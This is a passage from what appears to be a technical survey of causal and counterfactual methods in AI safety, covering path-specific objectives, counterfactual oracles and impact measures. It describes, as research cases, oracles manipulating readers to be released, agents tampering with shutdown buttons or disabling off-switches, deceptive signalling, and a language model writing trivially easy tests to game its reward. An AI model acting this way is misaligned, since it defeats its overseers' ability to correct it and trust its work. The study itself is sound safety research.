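Statisticians use the same replacement. Miles considers two HIV drug regimens that may differ partly because patients take the pills more consistently on one than on the other. The individual quantity gives each patient the adherence they would have had on the other regimen, while the substitute gives each patient a level drawn at random from patients with similar recorded characteristics. Miles proves that, without stronger assumptions, the substitute can produce a nonzero effect through adherence even when no patient has one. For the recommender, suppose the posts change the opinions only of users who click whatever their opinion. The posts then affect nobody's clicks through opinion, but a random draw also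 gives the changed opinions to users whose clicks do depend on opinion, so the calculated effect is not zero.

A newer method replaces only the recanting witness, and only on one of its two routes, with an independent draw from its distribution. The resulting effect is zero whenever the path affects nobody. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared this effect with the true path-specific effect in 320 simulated settings where effects could run in opposite directions for different people. The two differed in sign in 5 to 43 per cent of cases, and differed on which of two paths mattered more in 15 to 56 per cent. These differences depended heavily on the correlation between the witness's responses to the two treatments, which nobody can observe. The two effects are equal when the outcome is linear and the witness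 does not alter the influence of the later variable. For binary outcomes, Le and colleagues also derive limits on the gap between the two effects, and these limits can be calculated from data.

The policy baseline also depends on a good choice of policy. In their recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues use a policy that picks articles at random. In the barging example, a random policy would push the person into the river a third of the time on the first step. An agent scored against this baseline could try the blocked path, which does nothing, and then count on a one-third chance of finding the short way clear. That is worth at least 10/3, compared with 1 for the long way. Barging gets the same score as trying the blocked path, so the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid barging. *Constructive Alignment* adds that for human preferences, the right baseline depends on a person's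 culture and stage of development.

For the *state baseline*, the designer writes a rule for how the delicate state tends to change, without reference to any policy. In the simulation, each user's preference for their favourite type of article strengthens slightly at every step. The designer then learns how an action would perform if preferences followed the rule. A designer might fit the rule to a platform's records, but if a recommender was already running, those records would include its influence on preferences, and the rule would treat that influence as natural change.

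The *fixed state* requires only a record of the delicate state at one moment, and shows how an action would perform if preferences didn't change. This is a reasonable approximation over an afternoon, but over a year a recommender would choose posts for a voter as though their interest in last autumn's election had never faded. If the designer updates the record at every step, changes the agent has already caused become part of the new starting point, as when the error-prone agent finds the person in the river.

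All three methods also need to predict the reward when the delicate state takes the substituted value. This is an interventional quantity, but an experimenter usually cannot set a person's preferences. The designer then has to learn from people who already have the substituted preferences, and assume that they don't differ from other users in any other way that affects clicks.

### An earlier version with no default action

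Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's that already contains the random draw. Let $A$ be the agent's action, $B$ the channel it should ignore and $C$ the outcome. The agent chooses actions at random from a distribution $d$, and compares $d$ with each alternative $d'$ by calculating

$$v_d(d') = E[U(C)], \quad B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)),$$

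with $A$ drawn from $d$ and $A'$ from $d'$. The channel behaves as it would under the agent's actual habits, whatever alternative the agent considers. A distribution is optimal if no alternative scores higher against it. Both probabilities are interventional, so the objective needs no cross-world quantity.

In Taylor's example the channel is a shutdown button, and the utility depends on whether the button ends up pressed.

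| Action | What happens to the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | Stays unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The agent presses it | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | The operators press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Stays unpressed | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. An agent that always shuts down leaves the button unpressed, but if the button stayed unpressed, it would score higher by making paperclips. An agent that always makes paperclips gets the button pressed, but if the button stayed pressed, it would score higher by shutting down. The only solution is to do each half the time. Both actions then score 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it, so the agent has no reason to tamper. But its real utility is 0 either way, because it shuts down exactly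 when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips exactly when somebody will.

A commenter on Taylor's post describes another effect of the random draw. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will press the button, the agent sees the coin, and its utility rewards paperclips if the button is pressed and staples if not. The agent should use the coin to choose which to make. But Taylor's calculation draws the button's state independently of the coin, so the agent always makes whichever product has the higher expected utility under that draw. The later policy baseline avoids this problem because it predicts the delicate state from everything the agent currently observes.

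*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a response to Taylor's post, proposes a separate, fixed distribution of actions for the ignored channel, similar to a default action. One commenter objects that an agent could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. Given that the button is unpressed, the agent has almost certainly won, so the lottery looks excellent. This works because the proposal conditions on the state of the button. Taylor's formula instead sets the button by intervention, which leaves the lottery's outcome unchanged.

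### Later uses

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applied path-specific objectives to two small games with one time step. In the first, a player, who is strong 90% of the time, chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees the choice decides whether to attack. A weak player would rather retreat but gains by defending because the opponent takes defence as a sign of strength. When the researchers cut the path from the player's choice to the opponent's, the weak player learned to retreat, which is the honest policy.

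In the second game, the player can earn reward only by influencing another player's bet on a number. The first player usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong one. The path-specific objective cuts this path, so nothing the player does affects its score, and it learns nothing. This removes teaching and persuasion along with deception. A rival method, which checks each new policy for deception before adopting it, found the best honest policy in both games. It needs a safe starting policy, and its check covers every possible state of the game.

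*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step plus an overseer's rating of how useful the action is likely to be later. The rating must not depend on what follows the action. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates such incentives at every step. Because the method cuts all paths through later states, none of those states has to respond to two actions at once, and the designer does not have to estimate a history the agent did not influence.

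In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. Under the new method, it scored lower on its own tests but much higher on a separate set of good ones. An agent trained this way can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step, and it will not learn good long-term plans that the overseer fails to recognise. When the rating depended on observed outcomes, exploits that took several steps could reappear.

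## Counterfactual oracles: making the needed world happen by chance

A path-specific objective depends on how part of the world would have developed without the agent's influence. If the agent only answers questions, designers can sometimes create those conditions by leaving a few randomly chosen answers unread and recording what follows. AI safety researchers call a question-answering system an *oracle*, and one that learns only from its unread answers a *counterfactual oracle*. Counterfactual oracles are the clearest support for the view that experiments can provide the counterfactual information safety proposals need.

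### Predictions that change what they predict

Everitt and colleagues imagine a respected oracle predicting that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors who read the prediction may lose confidence and cause the company to fail. If the oracle earns reward for correct answers, it gains by causing the failure. In the causal influence diagram, a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the graph allows a control incentive.

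An oracle may also have several correct answers to choose from. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces a chance of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that becomes the actual chance. But in Heitzig's formula for how people react, announcing 0 results in a chance of 0.05, and announcing 1 results in a chance of 0.95.

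Suppose the oracle's penalty is the squared difference between its answer and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Its expected penalty is 0.09 for announcing 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.16 for announcing 0.8. It does best by announcing 0 or 1, which each have an expected penalty of 0.05, because either answer makes the startup's outcome easier to predict. This scoring rule rewards the oracle equally for pushing the startup towards near-certain success or near-certain failure.

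In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) plan for a worse case, in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle from its confinement, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give that answer to any question.

### Scoring only the unread answers

In the counterfactual oracle design, an *erasure event* occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer, and rewards the oracle. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read the answer.

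Let $F$ be the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months' time, and let $o$ be the oracle's answer. Write $E$ for the erasure event, $I_E$ for a variable that is 1 if erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an expected value. The reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o).$$

Here $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that its expected value is highest when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$. One such rule is $S = -(F-o)^2$. The expected reward is then

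$$\mathbb{E}(R) = -P(E)\left[\operatorname{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(\mathbb{E}(F \mid E) - o\big)^2\right].$$

Nobody reads the oracle's answer in these cases, so the oracle cannot change the mean or the variance of $F$. It can only reduce the squared term, which is zero when $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$.

The same holds for every rule of the form $S(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o)$, where $g$ is strictly convex. If $F$ has mean $m$, the expected score is the height at $m$ of the tangent to $g$ at $o$. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at $o$, so the oracle maximizes its expected score by choosing $o = m$.

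The oracle earns no extra reward for an answer that would persuade people to release it, because its reward is already fixed at 0 if people read the answer, and nobody reads the answer if the oracle could earn a reward. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with causal diagrams. No arrow leads to the reward from the world or the answer when people read the answer, and no arrow leads from the answer to the world when nobody reads it.

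The value $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ is associational, because it describes the cases in which erasure happened to occur. Random erasure makes it equal to an interventional quantity. Let $F_E$ be the value $F$ would take under erasure. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E) = \mathbb{E}(F_E \mid E) = \mathbb{E}(F_E) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid do(E)).$$

The first step holds because $F$ equals $F_E$ whenever erasure occurs. The second requires a random device independent of everything else that affects $F$. The last holds by the definition of an intervention.

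The second step can fail if people choose when to erase the answer. Suppose that when nobody reads the answer, a company makes a profit of 10 in calm weeks and 2 in turbulent ones. Both kinds of week are equally common, but the operators erase the answer only in calm weeks. An oracle that cannot tell the weeks apart will answer 10, although the average profit when nobody reads the answer is 6.

The counterfactual oracle does not require a cross-world quantity, despite its name. The derivation uses only one potential response, $F_E$, which the erasure events sample directly.

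### The company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 imaginary companies. If nobody reads the oracle's prediction, company $i$ earns a profit of $26 - i$. If people read it, the company earns 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For instance, company 20 earns 6 if nobody reads the prediction. If the oracle predicts 6 and people read it, the company earns $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$.

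The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company's identity as input, predicted that company's profit, and learned only from erasures. Its error fell to zero on unread predictions, but not on the predictions that people read. By the profit formula, if people read a perfect prediction of the unread profit, the actual profit is 30 per cent higher than predicted. The mean squared error on read predictions therefore settles at about 19 if the questions cover all the companies equally. To be right about company 20 when people read the prediction, the oracle would have to predict 10.5.

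The network learned the intended quantity. But it could only assign each company a number and had no way to manipulate anyone, so the case for safety still depends on the argument about incentives.

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, but the founder does read it. In the startup example, the chance of success with no information is 0.4, but announcing 0.4 lowers it to about 0.31. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities that remains correct after people read it, even if they act on only part of the set. A fixed rule selects the smallest such set, so the oracle has no choice to make. But calculating the set requires the chance of success after every possible report. These chances are interventional quantities too, and an outcome is observed only for the report the oracle actually makes. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate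 the chances for the other reports.

How much the objection matters depends on the question. An investor who wants to know next month's price needs a forecast that accounts for the effect of its own publication. Someone who asks about a danger wants to know what would happen without a warning, so they can prevent it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that we want predictions of risks to be self-defeating. A counterfactual oracle can give such a warning because preventing the danger does not count against its score.

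### The twin-network version

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the same idea with a *twin network*, a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual world but not in the counterfactual one. The copies share the same noise, and the reward depends only on the counterfactual world. No path leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions disappears.

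Taken literally, this diagram scores each published answer against what would have happened in the same case if nobody had read it. We can't observe that score, but training the oracle requires only the average score. Because erasure is random, the average of $S(F_E, o)$ is the same over read and unread cases, so the erasure events are enough to find the best answer.

A question about one particular published prediction would need a real counterfactual. Suppose that a company earns 4 or 8 with equal probability if nobody reads the oracle's prediction. If people read a prediction of 6, it earns 6.4 or 9.2, again with equal probability. At least two models fit these figures:

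| Profit if unread | Profit if read, model 1 | Profit if read, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 6.4 |

Model 1 follows the formula from the experiment. In model 2, publicity helps a company that would have done badly and hurts one that would have done well. Suppose people read the prediction and the company earned 9.2. Had nobody read it, the company would have earned 8 in model 1 and 4 in model 2. More erasures would not show which model is correct, since each one reveals only what the company earns when nobody reads the prediction. The oracle's forecast is 6 in both models, so it does not depend on which is correct. But a court would have to determine that to decide whether a forecast caused a particular bankruptcy.

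### What the erasures must provide

The incentive argument works for any positive probability of erasure, because $P(E)$ only scales the reward. It assumes that the oracle can already predict what happens when nobody reads its answer. An oracle that has to learn this needs actual erasures. If the operators erase one answer in a hundred, they need roughly 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions in one session, with a reward equal to the sum of their scores, so one erasure can produce many scored answers.

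Each erasure also deprives somebody of an answer. *Performative Prediction* (2023) discusses early-warning systems for students at risk of dropping out. If a warning leads a school to help a student, it can prevent the outcome it predicts. To train a counterfactual oracle for this purpose, the school would have to leave a random selection of warnings unread and let those students go without the help.

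The scoring system must be able to find the right outcome without human judgement. An oracle can give a useful answer about whether a medical treatment will work only if someone carries out the treatment when the answer is erased, because otherwise there is no result to score. The scoring system also has to read the answer, even when erasure hides it from people, so the oracle must not be able to gain reward by manipulating the scoring system.

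The oracle must also be unable to predict when erasures will happen. If it could tell that people were going to read its answer, every answer it could give would earn 0, so the reward would give it no reason to answer truthfully.

Finally, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Suppose they did this for company 20, and the second oracle had its own 1 per cent chance of erasure. The second oracle would predict 6, and people would usually read this prediction, making the profit 7.8. The first oracle would then learn to answer about 7.78. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that the operators want $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, E_2)$, the expected value when both answers stay unread, but the first oracle's reward leads it to report $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1)$.

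### Erasures that happen only in a model

Holtman's version simulates the erasures instead of carrying them out. The program keeps two models. The *learning world* represents the real situation, in which people see the oracle's answer on a screen. The *planning world* is a copy in which the screen is always blank. The program finds the answer that would best predict the future of the planning world and displays it in the real world. People can therefore read every answer, and the oracle still has no incentive to influence them, because no one in the planning world sees its answers.

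Holtman points out that the learning system must predict what follows a blank screen, which never occurs in its records. Suppose the oracle has always predicted 6 for company 20, people have always read the prediction, and the company has always earned 7.8. These records fit the formula from the experiment, by which the company would earn 6 if the screen were blank, but they fit equally well if the company earns 7.8 whatever the screen shows.

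A wrong guess can bring back the original problem. If the learning system assumes that a blank screen makes no difference, the oracle will change its answer to 7.8. When people read this, the profit rises to 8.88. If the system keeps the same assumption each time it retrains, the answer climbs towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction, even though the oracle has no incentive to make such a prediction.

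*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies this kind of failure in general. It proves that if a prediction is always a fixed function of a person's recorded features, the records do not identify how the prediction affects the outcome. One solution is to add random variation to the predictions and record them, but this reveals only the effects of predictions that people see. For company 20, it would show that the profit is $4.2$ plus $0.6$ times the prediction. It would not show that the profit is 6 when the screen is blank, because a blank screen is not the same as a prediction of 0, which would give a profit of 4.2.

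Holtman describes real erasures as a kind of exploration and suggests a substitute. The records may include times when people received an answer to another question, which told them nothing about the present one. The learning system could treat those times like blank screens. This assumes that the times when people ask about a company resemble the times when they don't. If investors mostly ask about companies in trouble, profits from the weeks when they asked about something else will be too high.

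### Asking a predictor to suppose that nobody will read its answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that learns to explain a fixed set of data and estimate probabilities, without pursuing goals. Its users could ask how likely an event would be if the answer had no effect on the world, perhaps because someone deleted it immediately, and they would not actually have to delete it.

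Bengio and colleagues worry that such a question may have no defined answer. The probability of $y$ given $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)}.$$

If $x$ contradicts the training data, the fraction's numerator and denominator are both zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. A system with a hidden goal could then use its choice of answer to influence the world. One proposed safeguard is therefore for users to keep their questions consistent with the data. Another is to have a second copy of the system check whether revealing the answer would cause harm, without changing the answer.

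A condition that is merely very unlikely can also cause trouble. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a model may then treat its input as part of a longer prompt written to extract a counterfactual prediction, and predict the rest of that prompt. Even if the model conditions on the event as intended, it may use the event as evidence. If people usually delete alarming answers, learning that someone deleted an answer makes bad news more likely. The model is then estimating $P(F \mid E)$, without the random device that would make it equal to $P(F \mid do(E))$.

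*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the proposal that avoids this by treating each released prediction as an intervention. It requires that when the system supposes a prediction is released, it changes its beliefs about the future but not about the past. The system's prior beliefs and data then determine a unique probability for every question whose condition has a positive probability.

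Even when a predictor gives a single answer, the data may not determine it. Suppose a predictor initially assigns equal probability to the two explanations of company 20's record, under which the company would earn 6 or 7.8 with a blank screen. Its expected value is 6.9. If people always read a prediction of 6, both explanations correctly predict a profit of 7.8, so more records can't favor either one. The predictor will keep answering 6.9, a figure that depends entirely on its prior beliefs.

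Bengio and colleagues offer two sources of evidence about the effects of predictions. They assume that every causal mechanism at work in the future has also operated in the past, so the system might learn from how people reacted to earlier forecasts. They also suggest creating small situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the training data. These experiments apply to the real questions only if people react to important predictions as they do to the ones in these small situations.

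Their design also withholds an answer if releasing it would add too much risk of harm compared with giving no answer. The deployment records, which they allow in later training runs, would therefore include cases with no answer, but these would be cases in which the system predicted that an answer would be dangerous. The records would not show what happens when people go without an answer that the system predicts is safe, unless the operators also withheld some of those answers at random.

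## Impact measures: comparing what happened with doing nothing

A counterfactual oracle's unread answers show what happens when an AI system has no influence. An *impact measure* also uses inaction as a reference point, but for an agent that acts in the world. It penalises the agent for the difference between the state it brings about and the state that would have followed had it done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room. A designer who rewards it for delivering the box may forget to mention the vase in its path. With a general penalty for changes, the designer doesn't have to list everything the robot should leave alone.

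### Choosing a baseline

At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the *baseline* state. The *deviation measure* $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices because each can cause its own bad behaviour.

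The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to reach a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline may take the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty, which is called *interference*.

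The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would still have eaten the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase towards a fatal drop, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can therefore gain by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

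*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase, when it does so. After that, the vase is safe in both the actual state and the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

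This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes its fall. Comparing *inaction rollouts*, predicted futures in which the agent does nothing further, fixes this. One rollout starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline state, and the vase breaks only in the first.

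Rollouts don't solve every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalises the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door. The paper therefore recommends the original inaction baseline, with a task reward that discourages bad offsetting, for instance by rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is off the belt.

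Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down. They suggest using a causal graph to separate the consequences of the goal, which the agent should leave in place, from other effects, which it may undo. The agent should then leave the rescued vase intact, because the vase's survival is a consequence of the goal, but it may close the door it opened only to get to the shop.

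Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. In a 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent with the stepwise baseline would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A designer could make "follow the road" the default, but would then need a new default for each kind of task.

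### Measuring the deviation

Deviation could be measured by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues show a weakness of this measure with an example in which a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, which is irreversible, or push it sideways, which is less damaging. But even the sideways push makes the exact starting arrangement unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both moves get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route and leaves the box in the corner.

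They propose *relative reachability* instead. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is the expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps that the best policy needs and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states:

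$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\{R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\}.$$

Pushing a box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box sideways.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect for goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues that goal as well as possible. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

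$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|.$$

Turner and colleagues divide this by $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, multiply it by a weight $\lambda$, and subtract the result from the task reward. The goals can be random. The idea is that breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified.

Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it also penalizes the agent for gaining abilities. If the agent's operators were about to shut it down, hiding would preserve its ability to pursue every goal, so a penalty that counted only losses would not discourage it from hiding.

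### An AI that is never switched on

An earlier proposal took the whole existence of the AI as the action to be compared. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine that the signal that switches on the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal arrives. The AI maximises $u - \mu R$, where $u$ is a bounded utility for its task, $\mu$ is a weight, and one version of the penalty is

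$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|.$$

Here $V_w$ lists the values of a very large number of features of world $w$, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of these features. Nobody has to measure these features, because the AI estimates both probabilities itself.

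The two probabilities are associational. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, though they remark in a footnote that a causal or counterfactual comparison might be preferable. If noise in the gas is independent of everything else, the conditional and causal versions agree, as they do when a random device erases an oracle's answers. But nobody will build the same AI thousands of times to collect cases where the signal was blocked. Armstrong and Levinstein also note that operators who saw a blocked signal would probably just try again, so the records would rarely describe a world without the AI.

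The penalty can also prevent useful work. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, a low-impact AI will not help deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, each of which works out one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each AI has to keep its impact low only in the case where the other is switched off. In that case the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so supplying just one has little effect. When both AIs are switched on, the laser hits the asteroid.

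They also worry about how to set the weight $\mu$. An operator might start with a very large $\mu$ and lower it in steps until the AI does something useful. But the AI might do nothing for a million of these steps, and the next one might take it straight past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour.

### One vase and three penalties

Suppose a vase in a busy room has a 50% chance of surviving the day, whether the agent does its task or does nothing. Let $V_{\text{noop}}$ be 1 if the vase would survive with the agent idle and 0 if not, and let $V_{\text{act}}$ be the same for the agent's actual behaviour. A designer might use the penalty $\max\{V_{\text{noop}} - V_{\text{act}},\,0\}$ to penalise the agent when the vase breaks but would have survived had the agent done nothing. The average penalty depends on how the two outcomes are related.

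| What decides the vase's fate in the two cases | Average of $\max\{V_{\text{noop}} - V_{\text{act}}, 0\}$ | Average of $\lvert V_{\text{noop}} - V_{\text{act}}\rvert$ | Difference between the average outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent coins | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Opposite sides of one coin | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The first and last rows are the same as models A and B, except that they concern a vase instead of an opinion. No trial can show which of the three rows is correct.

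The penalty in the last column requires only interventional information, because the designer averages each outcome separately and then compares the averages. In the other two columns, the designer compares the outcomes case by case and then averages the results, which makes the penalty a cross-world quantity. Both of these penalties, like the harm penalty, fail Koch and Imai's additivity test.

The published measures fall on both sides of this line.

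| Measure | What it compares | Level in a random environment |
|---|---|---|
| Any deviation from the starting state | The actual state and a recorded one | Interventional |
| Low impact with a noisy wire | Probabilities with the AI on and off | Associational, and equal to an interventional quantity if the noise is independent |
| Attainable utility preservation | Expected values of two actions in the current state | Interventional |
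| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | The actual state and the state had the agent never acted | Cross-world |
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline | The actual state and the state had the agent skipped its last action | Cross-world |

A small change in notation can move a measure from one level to another. Krakovna and colleagues restate attainable utility as the average of $|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)|$ over the auxiliary goals $r$, where $V_r$ is the value of a state. If nothing is random and each goal rewards only states, this equals the original measure up to scaling. In the busy room, with one goal that gives a reward of 1 for an intact vase, the original penalty is 0 and the restated penalty averages 0, 1/2 or 1.

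Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted requires counterfactual reasoning, while comparing two possible futures requires only causal reasoning. The claim about futures is correct if the agent compares two forecasts, but a penalty on the gap between two particular next states is still cross-world, even if both start from the same present. The stepwise baseline does reduce the problem, because chance events before the latest action are part of the known state. For example, a visitor who has already entered the room is there in both cases.

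The levels also stop mattering when the outcome of doing nothing is certain. A vase on a shelf in an empty room survives if the agent stays idle, so each of the three calculations gives the probability that the agent breaks it. In the sushi and vase environments, the belt moves exactly one square after each of the agent's actions, so both outcomes are fixed numbers and it makes no difference whether the designer averages before or after comparing them. An agent can therefore pass all these tests with a penalty that nobody could calculate in a busy room, where the outcome of doing nothing is uncertain.

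### How published algorithms handle chance

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimate reachability with an update that assumes an action always has the same result in the same state. They use a perfect model of the environment to get the results of doing nothing. They leave out stepwise results for one environment because its dynamics break the assumption behind their rollouts.

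Turner and colleagues learn the values $Q_i$ by trial and error. Each update moves an estimate a fraction of the way towards the latest result, and this fraction is called the learning rate. If the rate decreases suitably, the estimates approach the expected values that the penalty needs. Their default rate is 1, so each new result replaces the old estimate. This is harmless when results never vary, but in the busy room the estimates for acting and for doing nothing would each be 0 or 1, depending on the latest trial of each. Because these trials are separate, the penalty would average 1/2, as with independent coins, instead of 0.

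The later paper by Krakovna and colleagues proposes rewarding the agent for being able to complete possible future tasks, but only tasks that a reference agent following the baseline policy could also complete. In a deterministic environment, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The published algorithm draws the next states of the agent and the reference agent separately, as if by independent coin flips.

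Independent random draws for the agent and the reference agent can bring back the incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. If the agent does nothing, its own vase breaks while the reference agent's survives in $0.1 \times 0.9 = 9$ per cent of cases, and it then loses reward even though it has followed the baseline exactly. If it keeps the person away from the vase, it loses nothing. Their proof that the method creates no incentive to interfere covers only deterministic environments.

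In an appendix, they explain that the right comparison is with what would have happened on that particular occasion. If the person was going to knock over the vase, the agent should let it happen, and otherwise the vase should survive. They would condition on the environment's random seed, but say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments with unpredictable dynamics, instead uses the whole distribution of states that could follow if the agent did nothing as its baseline. This is an interventional quantity, though it requires a lot of computation. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities in the training penalty as well.

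### Gridworld results from 2018 to 2020

Early experiments tested whether each design choice caused the behaviour its critics predicted. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents for 10,000 episodes in each environment and averaged the results over 20 runs. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. With the inaction baseline, most versions led it to put the vase back. The stepwise baseline produced neither behaviour. In the box environment, penalising the difficulty of returning to the baseline failed with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility nearly always led to the safe route.

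They chose $\beta$ separately for each penalty and environment, using a performance score that recorded whether the agent behaved safely. A designer with such a score in a real application would have little need for an impact measure.

In another environment, the agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline and either discounted relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty also counted gains.

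Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random auxiliary goals could produce cautious behaviour. But their version without rollouts failed when the agent had two steps to disable an off-switch. The agent could still disable the switch after one idle step, so doing nothing once hardly reduced its ability to stay on. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is running, with their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch was 1. It would have been 250 if disabling the switch had been compared with actual shutdown.

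In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the future-task method interfered with the sushi in every episode without a baseline policy, but never did so once a baseline policy was added. When a neural network approximated the method, adding the baseline policy reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The approximation was less reliable in a harder puzzle with three boxes, where it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

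### Calibrated conservatism

For language-model agents, researchers have mostly studied side effects by testing models, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), although some newer systems block actions that are hard to reverse while the agent is running. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to such agents. They replace the values $Q_i$ with scores $q_i$ from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. A main agent proposes several actions, always including a cautious baseline action $a_0$, and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. The system then picks the action that maximises

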